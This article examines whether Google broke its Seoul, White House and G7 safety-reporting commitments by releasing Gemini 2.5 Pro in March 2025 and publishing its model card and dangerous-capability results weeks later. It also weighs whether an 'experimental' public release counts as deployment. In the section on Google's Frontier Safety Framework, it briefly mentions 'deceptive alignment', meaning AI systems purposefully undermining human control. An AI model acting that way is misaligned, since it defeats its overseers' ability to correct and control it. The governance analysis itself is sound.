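# The late Gemini 2.5 Pro model card and the charge that Google broke its Seoul safety commitments

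## The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the documents that followed

Google released its large language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. The model was developed by Google DeepMind, the company's AI division. Google published a short report three weeks later, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities nearly five weeks after the release. By then, the model had been available for free in Google's chatbot app for a month. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had promised governments that it would be open about how it assesses the risks of its strongest models. The delay started a dispute over whether it had kept that promise.

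### The launch

Koray Kavukcuoglu, chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, announced the model in a blog post, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). He called it Google's most intelligent model and wrote that it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". Reporters later quoted this phrase when noting that the safety report was missing. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. He also described it as a "thinking model", which works through a problem in steps before answering. It debuted in first place on LMArena, a public ranking based on which answers people prefer. It also scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, which was the best result at the time for a model working without tools such as web search. The post included a table of benchmark scores but no safety test results.

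The newsletter The Batch reported in *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its main rivals on seven of the 12 benchmarks in Google's comparison. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which finally appeared in April, also lists the scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model scored 84.0% with one try per question. No rival scored as high with one try, though Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% with several. Claude also led by 70.3% to 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the companies used different set-ups, so the gap is approximate. Google and its critics nonetheless agreed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the leading models. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing from PauseAI, the campaign group that later organised the protest, calls it "arguably the most capable"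 model that any company had released by then.

Google widened access quickly. On the first day it offered the model to developers through its Google AI Studio website and to subscribers of Gemini Advanced, the paid tier of its chatbot app. By 28 March Google (2025) had announced it to users of Workspace, its office software. On 29 March Google said on the Gemini app's X account that all Gemini users would get the model, because the team wanted it in more people's hands "asap". Android Authority (2025) reproduced the post, and Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March* listed the step among the month's achievements. A few months later Google said the app had 400 million users.

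PauseAI says free access for anyone began on 25 March, but free access in the app began on 29 March. PauseAI may be right about AI Studio, since Kavukcuoglu wrote at launch that Google would introduce pricing in the coming weeks.

Google gives each release a stage name. It called the March version "experimental" and later ones "preview", and the June version reached "general availability", Google's term for a stable release that customers can build products on. The public could use the model at all three stages, and whether an experimental release counts as deployment became one of the main points of dispute. Google titled its first model card, published in April, "Preview", but had run the card's benchmarks on the experimental model of 25 March. It corrected the label in May, two editions later, in a footnote to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that identifies the earlier card's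 model as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The first card therefore described the model that people had been using since the first day.

### Model cards and technical reports

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model, its limits and how the developer tested it. Some companies, including OpenAI, call theirs a system card. The practice comes largely from Google itself. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it, and eight of the paper's nine authors listed Google addresses.

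Mitchell and colleagues were concerned that companies were selling systems for tasks such as face recognition with hardly any documentation, and that flaws were discovered only after they had affected people. Their example is Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and who then showed with other researchers that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues recommended that developers accompany every released model with a record of one or two pages, with nine sections covering everything from basic details and intended uses through test data and results to ethical considerations and caveats. The core was test results broken down by group, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for, say, older women. They drew up two sample cards, one for a system that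 detects smiles in photographs and one for a system that detects abusive comments.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed that the card be released with the model, to inform people before they used it. They wrote that developers need not reveal private information or proprietary training techniques. Their list of sections did not include tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers of large language models adopted the name and format, and later began to report such tests there too. By 2025 Google said its cards were meant to give essential information on Gemini models, "including known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance".

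A technical report is longer than a model card, is written like a scientific paper and covers a whole family of models. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, the smaller 2.5 Flash and two older models. Most of it concerns engineering and performance, with safety evaluations towards the end. It describes, for instance, how the team spread the training over groups of 8,960 chips in several data centres, and gives the share of running time that went into useful computation as 93.4%. The April card has only one short paragraph on the model's architecture and a few lines on the hardware.

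The two documents also follow different timetables. Google wrote in the April card that it publishes a technical report once per model family, after the family becomes generally available. The report can therefore come months after the public first uses a model, as it did here. Until then, the card is the main place where outsiders can look for safety results, which is why the absence of a document only a few pages long drew so much attention.

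In the April card, Google also announced a third type of document, a regular series of reports on dangerous capabilities, and said one was "coming soon". Twelve days later, it instead published the results in a longer version of the card. The 9 May version no longer included the sentence about a separate series.

### The Frontier Safety Framework and the AI Security Institute

Google tests its strongest models for dangerous capabilities under a policy called the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced it on 17 May 2024, and the second version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), applied when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. The policy defines critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes measures against it. For example, a model would reach the level called "cyber uplift 1" if it helped attackers carry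 out a high-impact cyberattack with a tenth or less of the resources previously needed. The levels cover four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; the acceleration of AI research; and "deceptive alignment", which Google uses to mean AI systems purposefully undermining human control. Because Google tests at intervals, a model could pass a level between two rounds of tests. Google therefore sets an alert threshold, a test result far enough below the critical level that if a model stays under it, Google can assume no model developed before the next round will reach that level. When a model does reach an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which can include putting deployment on hold. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one alert threshold, for cyber uplift 1, but by Google's assessment it reached no critical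 capability level. Google has revised the policy twice since, in September 2025 and April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but neither revision applied to this release.

The UK AI Security Institute is a research body within the British government that tests leading AI systems, some before their public release, and informs policymakers about the risks. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when the government announced the new name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

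### Chronology

Google first publicly explained the missing model card in the second week after the launch. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a safety report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was experimental, as TIME later recounted. The report had still not appeared on 9 April, when *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) became the first prominent article to accuse Google of breaking its promises. After Google published the card on 16 April, Fortune quoted Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington, who called the documentation "meager".

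Google kept releasing new versions of the model in the meantime. *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* (Doshi, 2025) announced general availability on 17 June, and *Gemini 2.5* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025), published the same day, added that the stable version was identical to the 5 June preview.

| Date (2025) | Days since release | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" to developers and paying subscribers, without a model card | Kavukcuoglu |
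| 29 March | 4 | Google opens the model to all users of the Gemini app | Android Authority |
| 2 April | 8 | A spokesperson tells Fortune that a safety report is "forthcoming" | Nolan and Kahn |
| 3 April | 9 | Doshi explains the missing card by the model's "experimental" status | TIME |
| 9 April | 15 | Fortune reports an apparent violation of Google's promises | Nolan and Kahn |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes the first model card | Google |
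| 28 April | 34 | Google publishes an expanded card with results for dangerous capabilities | TIME |
| 6 May | 42 | Google releases a new preview version | Google |
| 9 May | 45 | Google updates the card to cover the new preview | Google |
| 5 June | 72 | Google's last preview version, the later stable model | Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick |
| 17 June | 84 | Google makes the model generally available and links to the technical report | Doshi |
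| 29 August | 157 | PauseAI's British branch releases the parliamentarians' open letter | TIME |

Some press accounts differ from this table. TIME put the Seoul summit in February 2024, as did Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* page, and the government published the companies' promises on the first day in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The mistake does not affect the substance of the charge, but it reverses the order of two events. Google published its Frontier Safety Framework four days before the promises, but with a February summit the framework would look like a response to them.

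Nolan also dated the longer report to late June, "months after the full version was released". But Doshi's announcement of 17 June already links to it, and two of the report's charts use data that the Gemini Team imported on 15 and 16 June, which is consistent with publication on the 17th. The report therefore came out with the generally available version, twelve weeks after the public first got the model. Accounts also differ on the length of the first card, from six pages in Fortune to eight in TIME. The card has a cover and seven numbered pages.

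In the 29 August letter, 60 members of both Houses of Parliament accused Google DeepMind of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

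## What Google had promised to publish, and when

Before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had signed two sets of voluntary promises about safety reporting, one at the White House in July 2023 and one at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Critics also hold it to a code of conduct the G7 issued in October 2023. Under all three, developers should report publicly on their strongest models. None has a deadline for those reports, and much of the dispute comes from that.

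### The Seoul commitments

The parliamentarians based their charge on the Seoul text, which consists of a general undertaking, a paragraph on best practices and eight numbered paragraphs. Sixteen companies, including Google, agreed to it at the summit, and the UK government added more signatories to the official page on 7 February 2025. The only calendar deadline is in the opening, where each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. Google had published its Frontier Safety Framework before it signed, so it met that deadline months early.

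The promises apply only to "frontier AI", which the companies define as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Google's own benchmark results put Gemini 2.5 Pro in this category.

The plainest promise to report on a model is in the best-practices paragraph, where the companies affirm their commitment to "current best practices" and list eight of them. One is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The paragraph has no deadline or exceptions, and it does not specify whether every release needs a report. This item also does not mention safety test results by name. A developer could arguably satisfy it with a document on what a model does well, where it fails and what people should use it for. Google had covered part of this on launch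 day, when Kavukcuoglu's post gave the benchmark scores.

Paragraph I, the only disputed clause that specifies a time, deals with testing. It says companies will assess the risks of their models "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". Google and its critics disagree on whether an "experimental" release counts as deploying, but either way "before deploying" applies to the assessment, not to publication. A company that finished its tests the day before a release and then published nothing for a month would have complied with paragraph I. Paragraph IV also covers the order of events inside a company rather than publication. Under it, signatories will set out processes for deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risks stay below thresholds fixed in advance.

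The Frontier AI Safety Commitments say that companies "will" assess risks, but only that the assessments "should" consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". Their examples of external evaluators are independent third parties, home governments and other bodies that those governments think suitable. A company that considers outside testing inappropriate for a particular model can therefore cite this wording in its defence, and the text has no criterion for deciding whether the company is right.

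Paragraph VII, which matters most for the charge, commits the companies to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above (I-VI)". One can read this narrowly, as a duty to explain a company's general approach, including how it tests, what its thresholds are and who is responsible. The heading over the paragraph supports that reading, because it concerns companies' "approaches to frontier AI safety". So does the UK government's press release on the deal, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), in which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, described the promise as transparency and accountability "on their plans to develop safe AI". Google's published framework would meet much of that duty.

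On a broader reading, the company has to account for each model. Paragraph I requires an assessment of "that model or system", and the public could hardly know that Google had assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro without some account of the assessment. Nolan and Kahn read the promise this way when they wrote that it covered risk assessments and their outcomes, although paragraph VII mentions only implementation. The broader reading fits the word "implementation" better, because a policy document shows what a company intends to do rather than what it has done.

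Under an exception in paragraph VII, a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". This would cover, for example, test questions that could help someone build a weapon. The exception does little to justify Google's delay, because it concerns what a company may leave out, and Google did publish results for dangerous capabilities 34 days after the release. It also applies only to the transparency promised in paragraph VII, not to the reporting in the best-practices paragraph.

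Companies "should still share" the more detailed information that they cannot publish with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". The signatories define a home government as "the government of the country in which the organisation is headquartered". Google has its headquarters in California, so its home government is that of the United States, as Nolan and Kahn also concluded. The case for treating Britain as the home government of the part of the company that built the model seems weak. The UK government's press release lists the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind", and Google DeepMind is based in London, but the commitments themselves name only "Google", and Google DeepMind is a division of it. Co-hosting the summit gave Britain no special claim to Google's unpublished results, though Google could still have shared them with the AI Security Institute as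 another trusted actor.

Under paragraph VIII, companies will explain "how, if at all," outsiders (governments, civil society, academics or the public) take part in assessing the risks of their models, judging whether their safety framework is adequate, and checking that they follow it. The words "if at all" mean that a company does not have to involve anyone. It could meet the commitment by saying that it involves nobody, but not by staying silent permanently. Nolan and Kahn argued that Google was potentially in violation because it had not answered their questions about whether British or American government testers had received the model. Their argument goes somewhat beyond the wording, which sets no deadline and does not require companies to answer reporters, so Google could still give the explanation in a later document.

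The opening of the Seoul text also recognises that signatories' approaches to the numbered paragraphs "may evolve", but commits them to making any change public and giving their reasons. In April, Fortune reported Bankston's view that the delay might reflect a new Google policy of withholding evaluation results until a model had reached all its users. If Google did adopt this policy, it had promised at Seoul to announce and explain the change. Google said only after the release that it publishes a fuller report once per model family.

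### The White House commitments

The eight best practices in the Seoul text follow, in the same order and largely the same words, the headings of eight commitments that Google and six other companies had made to President Biden's White House the year before. The Seoul text omits the explanations beneath those headings, and with them most of the detail.

Commitment 6 in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) begins with almost the same sentence about capabilities, limitations and domains of use. The companies then promise to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". This is clearer than the Seoul version, because it requires a report for each significant release. It also refers to a "public release", a term that covers an experimental model offered to everyone more easily than "deploying" does. The reports should include:

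- the safety evaluations that the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as it can responsibly make them public;
- any serious weaknesses that affect what people can appropriately use the model for;
- a discussion of the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, that the company used to judge whether the model was fit for deployment.

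A card with benchmark scores and a list of weaknesses might pass under the Seoul best-practices paragraph, but it would fall short here.

The scope is narrower than at Seoul. The promises about particular models apply only to those that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of models they must surpass include OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. "Current" could mean July 2023 or the time of each release. If it means July 2023, Gemini 2.5 Pro far exceeds the threshold. If it means the time of release, the model had to be better overall than everything else available in March 2025. That is less clear, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a higher score on SWE-bench Verified.

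Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House reworded the scope in September 2023, when eight more companies joined. The new wording compared models with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Google had signed in July, so the new wording may not have applied to it, but Gemini 2.5 Pro would meet it, since Google called it its most intelligent model. Nolan and Kahn thought the model "almost certainly" in scope. The newsletter Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* (2025), published in the week of the launch, called it clearly in scope, citing Google's own description of the model as state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks.

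The promises had not expired when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, though Google might have had a better defence if they had. Biden had left office that January, but the companies had made no reference to a president's term. They stated that they intended the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the United States had no such federal regulation in March 2025. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the commitments. "Intend" is weaker than "promise", and a company could presumably have withdrawn by announcing that its intention had changed. Google instead told reporters that a report was on its way.

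### The G7 code of conduct

The third text is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023). It covers "the most advanced AI systems" without defining a threshold. Action 3 calls for transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases". The suggested contents closely match the White House list: details of safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on society, and the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing). The G7 added risks to human rights and asked developers to keep the reports up to date. Action 1 calls for testing at several points, "in particular before deployment and placement on the market". Like the Seoul commitments, the code specifies timing for tests but sets no date for the reports.

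It is less clear that Google promised anything under the G7 code. Governments wrote the code as "voluntary guidance", and it consists almost entirely of things organisations "should" do, in proportion to the risks. On 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders called on developers to commit to applying it. Nolan and Kahn wrote that Google was among the companies that did, but Wang and colleagues observe that companies have not signed on to the code in the way they signed some national commitments.

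Google reported on its practices under the code in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), dated 18 April, two days after the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. One question was how the company's public reports reflect significant new releases, which was the point at issue that month. Google answered by referring to its annual progress report on responsible AI, which describes work across many releases. It wrote that it publishes model cards and technical reports "regularly", but did not say how soon after a release it would publish the card. The filing shows that Google accepts the code as a standard to report against. It does not prove that Google had promised to follow the code before it released the model, so the G7 text adds little to the case against the company.

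### Whether the promises imply a deadline

Critics treated the report as due on the day of release. The best support for this in any of the three texts is the White House's introduction, which describes a duty of companies to "make sure their products are safe before introducing them to the public". According to the introduction, this means testing the systems, submitting them to external testing, assessing the risks and "making the results of those assessments public". Taken literally, this puts publication before launch. But the introduction is the administration's summary of a principle, and the list of commitments that follows it doesn't use the word "before" in the duty to publish.

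Commitment 6 also supports prompt publication, because in it the companies acknowledge that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use. A card published in April comes too late for someone who starts using the model in March. Prompt publication should also be feasible. If a company used adversarial tests to decide that a model was fit for deployment, it had those results, which are part of the report, before it deployed the model. Google could reply that writing up results takes time, but that would explain a delay of days more easily than one of weeks.

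Because Google promised in Seoul to follow "current best practices", it can also be faulted for departing from what its rivals normally did. Transformer noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta had published system cards with their models. But Transformer, like Nolan and Kahn, also points out that OpenAI had released Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, without a card earlier in 2025 and published one only weeks later.

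However, the drafters did set deadlines when they wanted them. The Seoul signatories had to publish their frameworks by the French summit and assess risks before deploying, but they accepted no comparable deadline for reports on individual models. Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the text, and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Seven indicators concern public reporting, and none of these concerns timing. Google met six of the seven, missing only the one on adversarial testing. It was therefore keeping most of this promise, at least on paper, three months before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, but a late report would have earned the same score as a punctual one.

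The most reasonable reading is that Google had promised to publish promptly. If a company could keep the promise by reporting on a model years later, when hardly anyone still used it, the promise would be useless to users. But the texts don't specify a number of days, so they don't settle whether 22 days for a first card, or 34 for the results on dangerous capabilities, was prompt enough.

### What "voluntary" means

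Google signed voluntarily, and none of the three texts contains a penalty for a company that signs and then does not comply. The texts also give no court or committee the authority to settle disputes about what the promises mean, such as the one between Google and its critics over whether an experimental release counts. Even neutral readers find the wording hard to apply. Two members of Wang's team independently scored every company on every indicator, and they agreed in 75.6% of cases before discussion. The team names the ambiguity of the commitments as a core source of the disagreements.

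Monitoring is nearly absent too. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Two years later, Wang and colleagues found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor them. The Seoul signatories agreed in paragraph VI to review their own internal governance, but appointed no outside body to check on them. Sharing information confidentially with the home government could in theory make up for some of this, but Wang and colleagues found public evidence of it by the end of 2024 only for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

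The G7 code is a partial exception. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched the questionnaire that Google answered in April. The OECD describes it as a "monitoring mechanism", but the monitoring is weak because participation is voluntary and organisations describe their own practices. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

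That leaves public opinion to hold companies to the commitments. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, said in the Seoul press release that he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety. The public can do so only if companies publish the information, so a missing report is more serious under a voluntary system than it may seem. In the same release, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, said that regulation would have to accompany the commitments, and Tom Lue, general counsel of Google DeepMind, said that they would help establish important best practices. Governments have continued to rely on promises. Google signed another set at the White House in September 2026 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) and one in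 Britain soon afterwards (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

### The clauses compared

| Clause | Duty | Deadline | Exception or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, opening | Publish a safety framework for severe risks | The French summit, February 2025 | Approaches may change, with public reasons |
| Seoul, best practices | Publicly report capabilities, limitations and domains of use | None | None |
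| Seoul, paragraph I | Assess the model's risks | Before deploying; applies to assessment only | Consider external evaluations "as appropriate" |
| Seoul, paragraph VII, first part | Be publicly transparent about carrying out paragraphs I–VI | None | Added risk, or disproportionate disclosure of sensitive commercial information |
| Seoul, paragraph VII, second part | Share unpublished detail with trusted actors, including the home government (for Google, the US) | None | "As appropriate" |
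| Seoul, paragraph VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in risk assessment and oversight | None | "If at all": no duty to involve outsiders |
| White House, commitment 6 | Publish a report with four kinds of content for each significant public release | None | Dangerous-capability evaluations only as far as disclosure is responsible |
| G7, action 1 | Test for risks, internally and externally | In particular before deployment; applies to testing only | Guidance, in proportion to the risks |
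| G7, action 3 | Publish a transparency report for each significant release | None | Guidance, in proportion to the risks; the listed contents are examples |

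## Whether an "experimental" public release counts as deployment

The Seoul signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, so the charge against Google depends partly on when it deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro. For its critics that was 25 March, when the public could first use the model. Tulsee Doshi's explanation of 3 April, that the release was only experimental, points to a later date. As TIME recounts it, her argument has three premises:

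1. An experimental release is limited, and Google uses it to collect feedback and improve the model.
2. Google had already run safety tests on this model.
3. Google publishes the model card, with the results of those tests, when it launches the model for production.

On this argument, Google did not owe anyone a model card in March. But the argument assumes that the duty to report starts with the production launch rather than the first public use, and Doshi did not defend that assumption. Without it, the card could have been late even if all three premises are true.

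### How limited the release was

The experimental release limited developers to 25 requests a day, at up to five a minute, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025). That is enough to try a model out but not to run a product on it. This access was free, so PauseAI was right that people could use the model without paying from 25 March, at least through Google's developer tools.

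However, Google did not limit who could use it. In its developer documentation from that month, Google described experimental models as "available for all users". It said it releases them to gather feedback, to get updates to developers quickly, and to "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google". The last reason is closer to marketing than to testing.

In the chatbot app, Google limited the model to paying subscribers for the first four days. Abner Li reported the end of that requirement the same day in *Google is surprisingly rolling out Gemini 2.5 Pro (exp) to free users*, giving the subscription price as $19.99 a month in the United States. Li could not tell whether free users would keep the model once it was stable. The "testing phase" might therefore have reached more people than the finished product.

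When Doshi called such releases limited, every user of the Gemini app had already had access to this one for five days. The next day Google opened a paid preview for developers. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview pricing*, by the programmer Simon Willison, reports that a developer who had spent $1,000 with Google could now send 2,000 requests a minute with no daily maximum. That week Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, called the model "our most in demand", and The Decoder (2025) reported that demand from developers had risen by more than 80% that month.

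The evidence better supports the part of the premise about feedback. Willison noted that Google uses free-tier data, but not paid-tier data, to improve its products. When Google improved the model's coding in May, it wrote in the app's release notes that the change built on users' feedback. But Google also thanked users for feedback when it announced the stable version in June, so collecting feedback doesn't distinguish an experimental release from any other.

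The table shows the terms at each stage. Vertex AI is Google's platform for business developers, and its dates and terms come from Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025).

| From (2025) | Stage | Users and product | Price and limits | Warnings and terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental | Developers, through Google AI Studio and the programming interface | Free; 5 requests a minute, 25 a day | Not for production use; Google may swap the model without notice | SiliconANGLE; Google |
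| 25 March | Experimental | Gemini Advanced subscribers and some Workspace plans, in the Gemini app | $19.99 a month for US subscribers | "Early preview"; may behave unexpectedly and make mistakes | Li; Google |
| 28 March | Experimental | All Workspace users with the Gemini app; businesses on Vertex AI | No separate price announced | No warning in the Workspace announcement | Google; Google Cloud |
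| 29 March | Experimental | All users of the Gemini app | Free, with rate limits; subscribers could use it more and enter longer texts | May behave unexpectedly and make mistakes | Google |
| 4 April | Preview | Paying developers; businesses on Vertex AI from 9 April | From $1.25 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output; 150 to 2,000 requests a minute | On Vertex AI, "as is", possibly with limited support | Willison; Google Cloud |
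| 17 June | General availability | Developers and businesses | No changes from the 5 June preview | Stable, for production use | Doshi; Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick |

According to Google's developer change log, the free experimental version stayed available to developers alongside the paid preview until Google shut it down on 26 June.

### Tests before the release

Google has been consistent about the second premise. On 2 April it described the tests to Nolan and Kahn as "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". In the April card, it said that evaluators outside the development team carry out the assurance evaluations, and that its internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the data and "made release decisions". Google did not say whether the council had approved the March release or only the April preview.

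If Google ran safety tests before the March release, it treated that release as something that needed testing first, which is how the Seoul text treats deployment. The delay in publishing the model card would also be harder to excuse, because Google would have had results to report on the first day. This leaves open whether the tests covered dangerous capabilities.

### When a model reaches "production"

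The third premise is the weakest, because Google used "production" in more than one way. If the word means general availability, the model card was due on 17 June, and Google published it two months early. Google may have given in to criticism, but in that case Doshi's rule does not describe what the company did.

"Production" could also mean the paid preview. In the launch post, Kavukcuoglu wrote that pricing would let people use the model "with higher rate limits for scaled production use". Google introduced that pricing on 4 April, the day after Doshi's explanation. On this reading, the card was twelve days late under Google's rule.

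Google's formal definitions favour the later date. Google Cloud says previews are intended "for use in test environments only" unless Google states otherwise, and reserves "ready for production use" for general availability. But when Doshi announced the stable versions of 2.5 Pro and the smaller 2.5 Flash in June, she wrote that companies including Snap and SmartBear had already been using the latest versions "in-production" for weeks. Google did not change the 2.5 Pro model when it became generally available, only its label and guarantees.

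Google's labels were inconsistent between products. On 6 May it released an updated model to developers as a "preview", while its release notes for the app announced a coding upgrade to "2.5 Pro (experimental)". The AI Studio menu labelled experimental models "Preview".

A more serious problem is that some models never reach production. Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro, the predecessor of 2.5 Pro, to developers and subscribers on 5 February 2025. By early April, as Willison noted, it was replacing that model with 2.5 Pro. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's list of its cards, includes none for 2.0 Pro and explains in a footnote that Google released it "as an experimental model only". So the public used one of Google's leading models for about two months without a card. If Doshi's rule is right, a company could replace one experimental model with the next indefinitely and never have to publish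 a card.

### Google's publication policy and specialised variants

Under the policy in the April model card, Google does not publish a model family's technical report until general availability, and it publishes reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences." Neither schedule depends on when people start using a model, and Google gave no rule for when the model card itself should appear.

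Kevin Bankston, the governance adviser who had called the card "meager", also suggested that if Google reports once per model family, it might stop publishing separate results for versions that it fine-tunes. Fine-tuning means training a model further for a narrower purpose, such as coding or cybersecurity. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, relayed his concern that such versions can behave very differently from the original model. Cybersecurity is the only area in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold. A version trained further in hacking could plausibly come closer to the critical capability level, and a report on the original model would not show it.

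So far Google has done better than Bankston feared. Google DeepMind lists separate model cards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which operates software for the user. The list does not show how much these cards disclose. It has no separate card for the 2.5 text-to-speech models that Google released as previews in May 2025, though another card may cover them.

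The March release had a smaller case of the same problem. Google wrote in the app's release notes that the app used a "chat optimized version" of the experimental model, but it ran the April card's benchmarks on the developer version. Google did not explain the difference, though it may be trivial, and most of the public was using the chat version.

### The case for counting every public release

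The opposing, simpler definition is that a company deploys a model when it lets the public use it. The parliamentarians took this view in their August letter, where they wrote that calling a publicly accessible model experimental does not free Google from its safety obligations. Two critics defended the idea with a comparison to vehicles.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would accept a car or plane whose maker rushed it to market and looked into safety later. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory of the letter, asked TIME's readers to imagine a carmaker inviting the public to experiment with a vehicle and "[give] feedback when they crash".

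Both comparisons are stronger objections to releasing an untested product than to publishing test results late. Google maintains that it had tested the model, so a closer parallel is a carmaker that checks the brakes but publishes the results a month after the first sales. That is still objectionable, because buyers have to take the carmaker's word for it, but it is less alarming than selling a car with no working brakes. Most chatbot errors are also much less harmful than a crash.

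Croft's pedestrians are the strongest part of the analogy because, unlike a driver who knowingly takes an experimental car, they haven't accepted any risk. Most of the dangers in Google's Frontier Safety Framework also fall on people who haven't accepted the risk. If a model helped someone attack a hospital's computers, for example, the "experimental" label in the model menu would not have warned the patients.

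Still, there are good reasons to release models in stages. Developers cannot foresee everything that people will try, and a small first group of users can reveal failures before they affect many people. A rule requiring a full public report before any outsider used a model might discourage such trials, or push companies to go straight from internal testing to a mass launch.

Google itself provided a good example two months later, in May 2025, when it announced that it was taking extra time over Deep Think for "more frontier safety evaluations" and advice from safety experts. It gave the system to trusted testers first, then opened it to subscribers of its most expensive plan on 1 August, the date Google DeepMind's list also gives for the card. Google called Deep Think "experimental" too, so it used the same word for a trial with selected testers and a release to everyone with the app, although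 the argument for staged release supports only the trial.

### Five hard cases

Neither definition of deployment works in every case. Google's can be read as launching a model for production, and the critics' as making it available to the public.

**A closed test with 100 invited users** is not deployment under either definition. That seems right for the question of publication, since the developer can brief 100 people directly. Google Cloud calls such a test "early access" if it is for a closed group who may have to sign confidentiality terms, and "alpha" if it is for a limited set of customers. It did not use either name for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A closed test can still be dangerous if the model is capable enough and the developer chooses the testers carelessly, so there is still reason to assess the model beforehand.

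On sites such as LMArena, visitors compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. Gemini 2.5 Pro topped LMArena's ranking on the day Google announced it, so people had presumably been judging its answers before then. This counts as deployment under the public-access definition, although visitors can't look up the card of a model whose name they don't know. The developer should still know beforehand whether the model will give dangerous answers, because it is answering strangers' questions. A sensible rule would require the tests before the model goes on the site and the card when the company names it.

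The definitions clearly conflict over a free public beta. Under Google's definition, a beta with a billion users would not count as deployment as long as the company kept calling it a beta. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in roughly this position from 29 March, and a production launch seems unlikely to have added much to the public's exposure.

Critics would count a paid preview as deployment. Whether it meets Google's definition is unclear, for the reasons above. Payment matters less than what customers do with the model, because if a company builds a preview into its own product, that product's users may never see the developer's warning.

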